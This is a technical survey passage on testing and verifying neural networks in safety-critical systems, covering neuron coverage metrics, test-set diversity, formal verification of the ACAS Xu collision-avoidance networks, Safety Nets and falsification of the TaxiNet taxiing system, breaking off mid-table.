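Consider an invented network that compares two sensors. Each sensor gives a reading between 0 and 10, and the network should raise an alarm if the readings x and y differ by more than 5. It has four hidden neurons, each of which outputs 0 instead of any negative value:

- h₁ = max(0, x − y)
- h₂ = max(0, y − x)
- h₃ = max(0, x + y − 10)
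- h₄ = max(0, 10 − x − y)

The network adds these up as h₁ + h₂ + 0.6h₃ + 0.6h₄ and raises the alarm if the total exceeds 5. Since h₁ + h₂ is the difference between the readings, the network would be perfect if the other two weights were zero, but training has left a fault by setting them to 0.6.

| Input (x, y) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Total | Alarm | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: (9, 3) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7.2 | yes | yes |
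| Test 2: (2, 4) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.4 | no | yes |
| (6, 6) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | no | yes |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | yes | no |

With a threshold of 0, test 1 covers h₁ and h₃, or 50% of the neurons. Test 2 covers the other two and brings coverage to 100%. The network passes both tests, yet it raises a false alarm when both sensors read 10. That input activates only h₃, which test 1 already covered, so a tester who picks inputs to increase coverage has no reason to try it.

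k-multisection coverage, which another group introduced in 2018 with a tool called DeepGauge, is finer. The tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the share of sections that the tests reach. Suppose every neuron in the example ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5. There are then 20 sections, and the two tests reach eight of them, or 40%. The input (10, 10) pushes h₃ into a section that no test has reached, so the tester now has a reason to try it. But (9, 9) reaches the same section, with h₃ = 8, and the total of 4.8 correctly triggers no alarm. A tester who happened to try (9, 9) first would count the section as covered and miss the fault.

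Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the rule that tests must show each condition changing a decision by itself. They treat the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, write the target for a neuron i in one layer and a neuron j in the next as

change(i) and change(j) and no change(h), for every other neuron h in the same layer as i.

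To meet the criterion, the tester needs a pair of inputs. A "change" can mean that a neuron switches on or off (a sign change) or that its value shifts (a value change). Either kind of change can apply to either layer, so there are four variants.

The last two rows of the table form such a pair. Between them, h₃ rises from 2 to 10, the other three neurons stay at 0, and the alarm switches on. In the thrust-reverser code, a pair like this confirmed that a condition named in the requirement had its intended effect. No requirement mentions h₃, so this pair shows only that h₃ affects the alarm. To learn that it should not, the tester still has to compare the alarm with the rule about the sensors.

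### How much the figures depend on the settings

Usman and colleagues used standard sets of 10,000 test images to measure coverage in LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and ResNet20, a larger one that sorts colour photographs into ten classes.

| Measure | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 99% |
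| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% | 14% |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95% | 99% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60% | 71% |
| MC/DC, sign change in both layers | 6% | 25% |
| MC/DC, value change in both layers | 100% | 99.6% |

For ResNet20, raising the activation threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts neuron coverage from 99% to 14% with the same network and tests. Statement coverage needs no threshold because a program statement either runs or doesn't, so testers can be required to execute every statement. A 90% neuron coverage target would mean little without a threshold, and the requirements for a pedestrian detector give no basis for choosing one.

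Neuron coverage is easy to achieve at low thresholds. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%. In Sekhon's own experiments, two images activated every neuron in LeNet-1, and further testing found many more wrong answers. Coverage can rise more slowly, as when ten random images covered an average of only 30.5% of the neurons in three versions of LeNet.

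Usman and colleagues also built test sets of 800 images of digits, some with all ten digits and some with only one. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 was 100% for all of them, so a test set that lacked nine of the ten digits looked complete. Most of the other measures rose as the sets became more varied, but two of the MC/DC variants stayed at 0%.

### From DeepXplore to the first doubts

DeepXplore uses coverage to create new tests as well as to judge old ones. It alters an existing image in small steps, searching for a version that activates new neurons and makes several networks trained for the same task disagree. It counts a disagreement as an error, so people do not have to label every altered image. Sekhon found that this method misses inputs on which all the networks make the same mistake and flags some correct answers as errors. Butler and Finelli's objection to majority voting also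 applies here, because the independence of the networks limits how reliable the comparison can be.

Tools of this kind find many inputs that a network gets wrong, but coverage may contribute little to their success. Guo and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Li and colleagues attributed the success mainly to the search for adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool the network. When Li and colleagues used natural images instead, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the share of images that a network misclassified.

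In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests. They examined whether the generated images exposed errors and looked natural, and whether the network's answers were spread evenly over the classes. According to Guo and colleagues, the results cast doubt on neuron coverage as a meaningful target and suggested that raising it could make a test set worse in other ways. In the same year, Yang and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial attacks exposed more errors than coverage-guided tools did. The number of new papers on coverage dipped slightly in 2021, which Guo and colleagues connect with this scepticism.

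### A comparison with input diversity

These studies mostly counted wrong answers. Fifty wrong answers may reveal only one weakness, if all fifty come from sloppy sevens that the network reads as ones. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore tried to count distinct faults. They tested six combinations of five networks and four public image collections (objects, clothes, handwritten digits and house numbers).

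A network has no faulty line to point to, so they estimated the faults in three steps:

1. They ran each network on its training and test images and collected the ones it got wrong.
2. They described each of these images by 512 features, together with its true class and the class the network had chosen.
3. They used a clustering algorithm to group similar mistakes, counted each group as one fault, and discarded the few mistakes that fitted no group.

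This gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check whether the images in a group shared a cause, they took the ten largest groups for each of two networks. For each group, they retrained the network with 85% of the group's images added to the training data, then tested it on the remaining 15%. The retrained networks got 67% and 69% of these images right on average, up from zero, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Retraining evidently repairs some unrelated mistakes as well, so the gap of about 39 percentage points is better evidence of a shared cause than the rise from zero.

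As a rival to coverage, they tried geometric diversity, which measures how different the images in a test set are from one another. Each image becomes a list of features, and the lists form the rows of a matrix V. The score is

G = det(V · Vᵀ),

the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Take two images with two features each. If both have the features (1, 0), they span no area and G is 0. If the second has (0.8, 0.6), G is 0.36, and if it has (0, 1), G is 1. A set full of near-copies therefore scores close to zero, however large it is. In a preliminary check, the score rose steadily as the group mixed more classes of image into sets of 100.

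For the main experiment they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They then calculated how well each measure's ranking of the 60 sets agreed with the ranking by number of faults found. Six combinations and five sizes give 30 comparisons per measure:

| Measure | Comparisons with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 of 30 |
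| k-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Coverage of the most active neurons in each layer | 4 of 30 |
| Basic neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |

Four other coverage measures gave between zero and three positive results. At the significance level used, chance alone would produce about one positive result in 30, so basic neuron coverage did hardly better than chance. Diverse sets did not have higher coverage either, as only 13 of 175 comparisons between geometric diversity and the coverage measures gave a significant positive correlation.

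The result is strong evidence against coverage but weaker evidence for diversity. The correlations for geometric diversity were consistent but modest, typically around 0.3. If both scores are normally distributed, the more diverse of two test sets finds more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Diversity's advantage appears only when faults are counted by clustering, since neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of wrong answers.

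The diversity score and the fault clusters use features from the same source, so a test set whose images are spread widely in this feature space might touch more clusters for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this effect by clustering all the test images, including those the networks got right. Test sets that touched more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A better test would repeat the study with one set of features for diversity and a different set for clustering the faults.

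### In what sense the diversity measure is black-box

The features come from VGG-16, a separate network that other researchers trained on a public collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call their measure black-box because it needs no access to the network under test, not even to run it. This is useful if a supplier keeps that network secret. However, the features are activations from one of VGG-16's later layers, so the tester needs full access to VGG-16's internals.

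The method is therefore black-box only with respect to the component under test, because the tester still has to trust VGG-16, another learned component. A safety argument that relied on the score would also have to show that VGG-16 distinguishes between inputs whose differences matter for the task. VGG-16 was trained on ordinary photographs and might not distinguish well between two infrared images when only one contains a pedestrian. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, it would be at usage level B because engineers use it only during development.

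### Why the analogy with code fails

Structural code coverage assumes, though testers seldom say so, that inputs exercising the same code tend to pass or fail together, so one test of a branch can stand in for many others. This assumption is imperfect even for ordinary programs, and it fails for neural networks. In the invented sensor network, (6, 6) and (10, 10) activate the same neuron, but only one of them produces a false alarm. Usman and colleagues point out that almost every test exercises almost every neuron in a network, and that the network's behaviour changes because the neurons' values differ. A measure that records only whether a neuron was active therefore discards most of the information that determines the output.

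Finer sections recover some of this information, but with k = 1,000 sections per neuron, a network of a million neurons has a billion targets to cover, and nobody knows which of them matter.

The second difference is that engineers can trace a gap in the coverage of aircraft code to a requirement, but they can't do this with a neuron because no neuron implements a requirement. Usman and colleagues show a small network in which one neuron never activates, and suggest that either the neuron is unnecessary or the tests are inadequate. Coverage measurements can't determine which explanation is correct. Removing the neuron would not change any test result, but it might be the neuron that responds to something the tests left out, such as wheelchairs.

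### Coverage for generating tests and spotting unusual inputs

Defenders of coverage can reply that it may still be useful for purposes other than judging a test set, such as guiding the search for new tests. Most tools that use it this way repeatedly alter existing inputs and keep the versions that reach new neurons or sections, on the theory that unexplored behaviour is more likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues judge that researchers have not yet studied well enough how much the coverage guidance itself contributes. Riccio and colleagues (2023) found that test generators often change an image so much that its original label no longer applies, in which case an answer counted as wrong may be right.

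The evidence is stronger for using coverage to detect unusual inputs. Usman and colleagues put a backdoor in a digit-reading network by adding a white square to 600 of its 60,000 training images, so that it would read any digit with the square as a seven. They then replaced up to 10% of 1,000 test images with marked ones. Coverage rose under five of the 14 coverage settings they tried, including k-multisection coverage and two measures that count activations outside the range seen in training. Basic neuron coverage and MC/DC did not reveal the marked images at any setting. When they used adversarial images instead of marked ones, coverage rose under ten of the 14 settings.

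Accuracy also fell in both experiments, but measuring it requires labels, which a car on the road does not have. Rossolini and colleagues (2023) therefore use activations outside the training range to calculate a confidence score while a network is running. Used this way, coverage serves as a runtime monitor with the same task as SMIRK's autoencoder, and engineers would have to judge it by the same criteria: how many unusual inputs it catches and how many real pedestrians it rejects.

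A third use is to decide which images people should label first, since labelling is expensive. The evidence is mixed. In two of the comparisons that Guo and colleagues review, measures of the network's uncertainty worked better than coverage. In a third, from 2024, a measure of how far an input's activations lie from those seen in training worked best.

### Transformers and standards

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from small networks. Of the 89 papers in the survey by Guo and colleagues, 64 use the same collection of handwritten digits and 50 use a version of LeNet. The only coverage measure they list that was designed for transformers, the type of network behind large language models, is MNCOVER (2022). It applies the k-multisection idea to a transformer's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, and leaves out words and relations that seem unimportant.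 Guo and colleagues describe coverage for GPT-style models and image transformers as largely unexplored. One obstacle is the amount of computation, because such models can produce billions of intermediate activations and most coverage tools redo the whole calculation for every new input.

They recommend that researchers stop adapting measures from ordinary software and design new ones around what a test is meant to establish, such as robustness or fairness. So far, coverage has correlated only weakly with either.

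In aviation, structural coverage rules apply to the code that runs a network but do not require coverage of its neurons. Usman and colleagues thought in 2022 that measures of this type were more likely than others to enter certification because they resemble established ones, but they named no standard that required them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a car maker citing neuron coverage would have to justify it in the assurance argument. Aghababaeyan and colleagues advise testers to check first whether a measure correlates with faults, and by their count basic neuron coverage would usually fail that check.

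## Aircraft collision avoidance and proofs about small networks

Formal verification uses a network's internals more ambitiously than neuron coverage does, because it aims to prove how the network behaves on every input in a stated range. Much of the research on such proofs has used the same example, ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu is an unusual learned component because its networks replace a table that already gives an answer for each situation it lists.

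### A table too large for the aircraft

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a family of systems intended to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second, it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which means no action is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

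The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and each outcome has a penalty. Dynamic programming, an optimisation method, then calculated a score for every advisory in every listed state, so the designers did not write the rules for this choice themselves. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, the ACAS Xu table takes more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB of memory.

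Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers, and together they take up less than 3 MB. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, and a fault could lie between any two tested inputs.

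### Splitting neurons into linear cases

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the same type as in the two-sensor example above. A ReLU is active when it passes on a positive value and inactive when it outputs 0 instead of a negative one. In either state, its output is a linear function of its input, and mathematicians have long had efficient methods for solving linear inequalities. Proofs about a range of inputs are difficult because a neuron may be active for some inputs in the range and inactive for others.

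Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- y = a + b

Suppose the requirement is that y must never exceed 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. To prove it, a verifier looks for a violation in each combination of neuron states:

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Possible values of x | Output y | Can y exceed 1? |
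|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x | no |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x | no |
| active | active | 0 only | 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | 0 only | 0 | no |

No case allows a violation, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs in the range. If the limit on y were 0.5, the top row would give a counterexample, such as x = 0.8.

Two neurons give four cases, but n neurons can give 2ⁿ, so 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, an algorithm developed by Katz and colleagues, avoids examining most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by letting values temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing them. For instance, to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5, it starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. To match this, it raises a to 0.5, which requires x to be 0.5. The input to b is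 then −0.5, so b is correctly 0, and the search ends without splitting either neuron into cases.

Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases, active and inactive, only after repeated repairs fail. It also tracks the range of values each neuron can take, since a neuron whose input cannot be negative must be active. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons often determined the state of all the others.

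Verification time can still grow steeply, because each additional undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids very rapid growth in the worst case. Wider input ranges also tend to take longer to check because they leave more neurons undecided. In one robustness test, proving that the advisory stayed the same took six seconds when each input could vary by 0.01, and about four hours when it could vary by 0.1.

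### What ten properties established

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the prototype. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours in total. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

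Some properties were false. One was that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network either repeats that advisory or declares the aircraft clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. This confirmed a disagreement with the table already seen in simulations, and the planned remedy was to retrain the network.

Reluplex also found that 35 networks violated a rule that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far away and slow. The behaviour proved acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The mistake was in the rule, so verification had exposed a validation problem.

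The proofs also rely on rounded numbers, which Reluplex uses because exact arithmetic would have been too slow. Reluplex checks and corrects the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have since become much faster. Developers compare them each year in the VNN-COMP competition, which runs the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine additional benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools in its results.

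ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks. It now has 186 problems, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six properties on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all of them, including every problem on which Reluplex ran out of time. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT solved each of the first 45 problems in less than three seconds. Some of the gain comes from better hardware, but the methods have also changed.

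In both years, the best tools combined bound propagation with case splitting and ran on graphics processors. Bound propagation calculates limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. In the two-neuron network, a and b can each be at most 1, so adding their limits shows only that y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1. Linear bounds keep some of the relation to x. Between −1 and 1, a is never more than (x + 1)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the proof needs no splitting. On larger networks the bounds are usually less exact, and the tools split the problem into smaller ones until the bounds are tight enough.

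Results on other benchmarks from 2026 show how far this approach extends:

| Benchmark | Network | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 | image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Challenging certified training | image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic sign recognition | simplified networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

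Size alone therefore no longer rules out a proof, as it generally did when Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020. But each VGG-16 problem concerns small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, while the ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of encounters. On the traffic sign benchmark, no tool proved a single network robust around any of the chosen images. (The designers of the certified training benchmark deliberately included problems that had defeated a leading verifier, so its 38 of 60 understates how such tools do on typical images.)

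Verifiers can also produce incorrect results. On the regular benchmarks, the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result, while fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, including violations reported without a valid counterexample. Vibecheck came second and had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning built mainly by prompting an AI model.

Errors are hardest to detect when a tool wrongly declares a property proved and no other tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also received three penalties on ACAS Xu. A safety case that cites a proof therefore needs evidence about the tool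 as well as the network. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of the original ten properties concerns a single calculation by one network. They do not cover what happens over the next minute, as the aircraft turns, the inputs change and the system switches between networks. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed-loop behaviour in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

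They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Real conditions are harder, so the system should at least be safe under these assumptions. They defined a collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation.

Their method works backwards from collisions. They simplified the system by rounding positions, speeds and headings before each calculation, so that a network receives only a finite number of inputs. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program works out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this step until no earlier state is possible or the aircraft are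 more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. If the aircraft get that far apart, the program has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks, without rounding, some still ended in collisions. In one, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn immediately, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an advisory not to turn might help.

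In a more worrying case, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. In another, with a relatively slow intruder, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°, although the real direction has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely root cause.

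All of this is consistent with the proof that a network never advises clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. That property requires a turn, but not the correct turn, a turn early enough to help, or a consistent advisory in the following seconds. It also does not apply to an intruder approaching from behind. Because a proof covers every input in its stated range, people can easily assume it establishes more than it does. To infer safety from these properties, engineers would also have to show that aircraft which always satisfy them never collide, and Bak and Tran's paths show that this is impossible for these networks.

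Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. They restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, and found no path to a collision. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, because the original networks could behave differently between the rounded values.

They also ran simulations to see whether random testing would have found the same problems. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would have contained no collisions. In 150 million simulations with changing vertical separation, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second. The simulations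 drew speeds and directions uniformly instead of according to real traffic, so these figures do not estimate the risk in service.

### Searching for likely failures from outside

Adaptive stress testing addresses the weakness of random simulation while treating the system under test as a black box. An algorithm learns to control the disturbances in a simulator, such as the intruder aircraft's manoeuvres, to perform what Corso and colleagues call most-likely failure analysis.

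*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains the usual scoring. If an encounter ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which steers it toward bringing the aircraft closer together. A failure carries no such penalty. The score also rewards likely disturbances, typically by adding the logarithm of each one's probability. Suppose one collision requires a single event with a probability of 0.01, and another requires three independent events with a probability of 0.001 each. The natural logarithms total about −4.6 for the first collision and −20.7 for the second, so the first scores higher.

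This is again a Markov decision process, the same type of model that produced the ACAS X tables, but now the surroundings take the actions and the aim is to cause a collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), researchers applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X itself, not its neural-network version. They found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the development team. The method does not need to observe the simulator's internal state because it can control an encounter through the seed of the random number generator.

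The same researchers compared ACAS X with TCAS, using a variant of the search that looks for failures relative to a baseline. A relative comparison is useful because no collision avoidance system can prevent every collision, for instance if a faster aircraft is deliberately steered into another. The results gave the researchers more confidence that ACAS X would be a significant improvement. They became part of the system's certification case, and RTCA, the US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X. Unlike Bak and Tran's method, the search cannot prove that a class of failures is absent.

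### Safety Nets: storing the network's errors

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, find all of a compressed network's disagreements with the table and store the correct answers separately, rather than trying to prove that the network has no errors. They call the combination of a network and its list of corrections a Safety Net.

Safety Nets were built for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and has 40 networks, each covering a grid of 53,792 points (32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings). VCAS gives vertical advisories, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and has nine networks, each covering a grid of 4,053,465 points.

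The construction has three steps:

1. Train each network on every point in its grid.
2. Run it on every point again and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each point where they differ, with the correct advisory, in a lookup table.

In operation, the system first checks whether a correction is stored for the current point and uses the network only if there is none. If the lookup software works correctly, the system cannot give a wrong advisory at a grid point.

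The developers held back no data to measure generalisation, because each network is meant to memorise its grid and there are no other points to generalise to. The choice of network affects only the size of the system. A network with more errors needs a longer list of corrections, but the combination of network and corrections is still exact. Christensen and colleagues varied the number of layers and neurons to make this combination as small as possible, and got the best results with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons.

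| System | Entries the networks reproduce | Networks | Corrections | Combined size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

For VCAS, an error rate of 2.23% on a grid of this size amounts to more than 800,000 corrections, which take up over 99% of the system's memory. Both systems would fit in the 512 MB of the GE computer. On an ordinary desktop processor, an advisory takes less than 50 microseconds, compared with the one second available.

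Safety Nets save less memory than Christensen and colleagues' comparison with ACAS X suggests. The 4 GiB table that ACAS X needs covers many more situations and holds a score for every advisory. A Safety Net only has to return the best advisory at each grid point, which one byte can record. A plain array with one byte per point would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, less than the array. The HCAS networks would still be larger than the array, even without any corrections.

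Compression would matter more at full scale. For example, HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would require about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They present their work as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate of the size of a certified system.

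### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point. The HCAS grid includes distances of 3,000 and 4,000 feet but nothing in between, and its angles are 9° apart. A Safety Net therefore moves each measurement to the nearest grid point before it looks up the advisory. The original table-based systems instead interpolate, taking a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding points.

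These methods can disagree. Suppose that higher scores are better, as in HCAS, and that only the distance varies:

| Distance | Score for a left turn | Score for clear of conflict | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 feet (grid point) | 0.9 | 0.1 | turn left |
| 4,000 feet (grid point) | 0.4 | 0.6 | clear of conflict |
| 3,600 feet (interpolated) | 0.6 | 0.4 | turn left |

At 3,600 feet, the original method would advise a left turn. The nearest grid point is 4,000 feet, so the Safety Net would advise clear of conflict. The guarantee of 100% agreement with the table does not rule out this difference, because it applies only at the grid points.

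In an earlier version of the idea, Damour and colleagues (2021) aimed for agreement over continuous regions. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the developers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes, with boundaries at the table's grid values. For each box, a verifier calculated which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it and checked whether they were consistent with the table. The developers first tried a fast bound-propagation tool, then used Reluplex and another solver on the boxes it could not decide. If the property remained unproved for a box, they stored the table's entries for it.

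This is a stronger result, because one proof covers infinitely many inputs. It also takes more computation, and the developers limited it to aircraft with no vertical separation and one fixed speed each. Checking individual points requires only running the network, so it works for any architecture and let Christensen and colleagues cover their whole grid. They leave continuous regions for future work.

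Bak and Tran point out that rounding the inputs makes a system behave like a large lookup table, whatever network is inside it, and that this could make it attractive for certification. In principle, engineers could analyse such a system in the closed loop by working backwards from collisions, as Bak and Tran did.

### The table as a complete specification

Safety Nets are possible because the table is a complete specification on its grid. Each entry gives one state and the required advisory, so a tester can check any answer automatically. For a pedestrian detector, people must make that judgement for each picture. Testers also check every point on the grid, so they don't have to ask whether a sample is representative. Christensen and colleagues use this to address several objectives for learned components set by EASA, the European aviation regulator, including one that requires a limit on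 generalisation error, which is zero by construction on the grid.

Checking that a network agrees with the table is only verification. Validation is still needed to establish whether the table's advice is safe, because a Safety Net also reproduces any bad advice in the table. Bak and Tran tested the compressed networks but not the table, so their results don't show how many of the collisions came from compression errors and how many from decisions the networks had learned to copy. If an intruder comes into range too late for a slow aircraft to escape, correcting the network's disagreements with the table may not help. Engineers would have to change the table or the system's range, and they would need to test whole encounters to discover this.

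Perception networks have no table of this kind to start from.

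## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft verified in four ways

TaxiNet is a perception network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from pictures taken by a camera on the wing. Boeing developed it as an experiment for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Several research groups have tried to verify it by very different methods. They used different versions of the network and different safety limits, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they all faced the same problem.

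### The loop and the missing requirement

From each picture, TaxiNet estimates two numbers. Cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and heading error is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A controller turns them into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position. In one version of the system, the rule is

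steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error,

with distances in metres and angles in degrees. If the network places the aircraft 2 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers about 1.5 degrees back towards the centreline. Engineers can analyse this rule and the aircraft's movement by ordinary methods, so the network and its camera are the only difficult parts.

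Engineers can state a range for each input to ACAS Xu, but TaxiNet's inputs are pixels. Even the smallest version takes images of 128 pixels, which with 256 shades of grey allow about 10³⁰⁸ different images. Nearly all of them are noise and show no runway, so they have no correct answer. To require that the network be correct for every possible image, engineers would therefore have to specify which images show a runway, and from what position. Doing that in terms of pixels would mean solving the problem they use the network to solve. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established method for modelling the range of real-world images mathematically. Engineers could instead require that small changes to an image leave the estimate almost unchanged, but this would not cover a shadow or a skid mark, which changes many pixels by a large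 amount.

All four groups therefore stated their requirements in terms of the aircraft's position. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also recommend, in general, analysis of the whole system first and the learned component second. The four groups differ in how they represent the step from the aircraft's true position to the network's estimate of it.

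### Searching simulated scenes for failures

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, treated TaxiNet as a black box and used falsification. Boeing's team did not tell the testers which images it had used in training, so the testers could not target known gaps. For each run, the VerifAI toolkit chose six values: the aircraft's position along the runway, its position across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The X-Plane flight simulator then generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion for 30 seconds.

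Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the runs could start up to 8 metres away, the testers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within that limit, after which it had to stay there. Of more than 4,000 random runs, 55.2% met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. The testers then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. All of them succeeded, so the network's errors had caused the original failures.

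To find out what triggered the errors, the testers plotted the results against each of the six values. The aircraft did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. It also did worse on clear afternoons than on cloudy ones. To explain this, the testers compared the pictures and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared, so they had found a cause without examining the network's weights.

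They then trained new networks on the same number of pictures as the original, but from more varied scenes:

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
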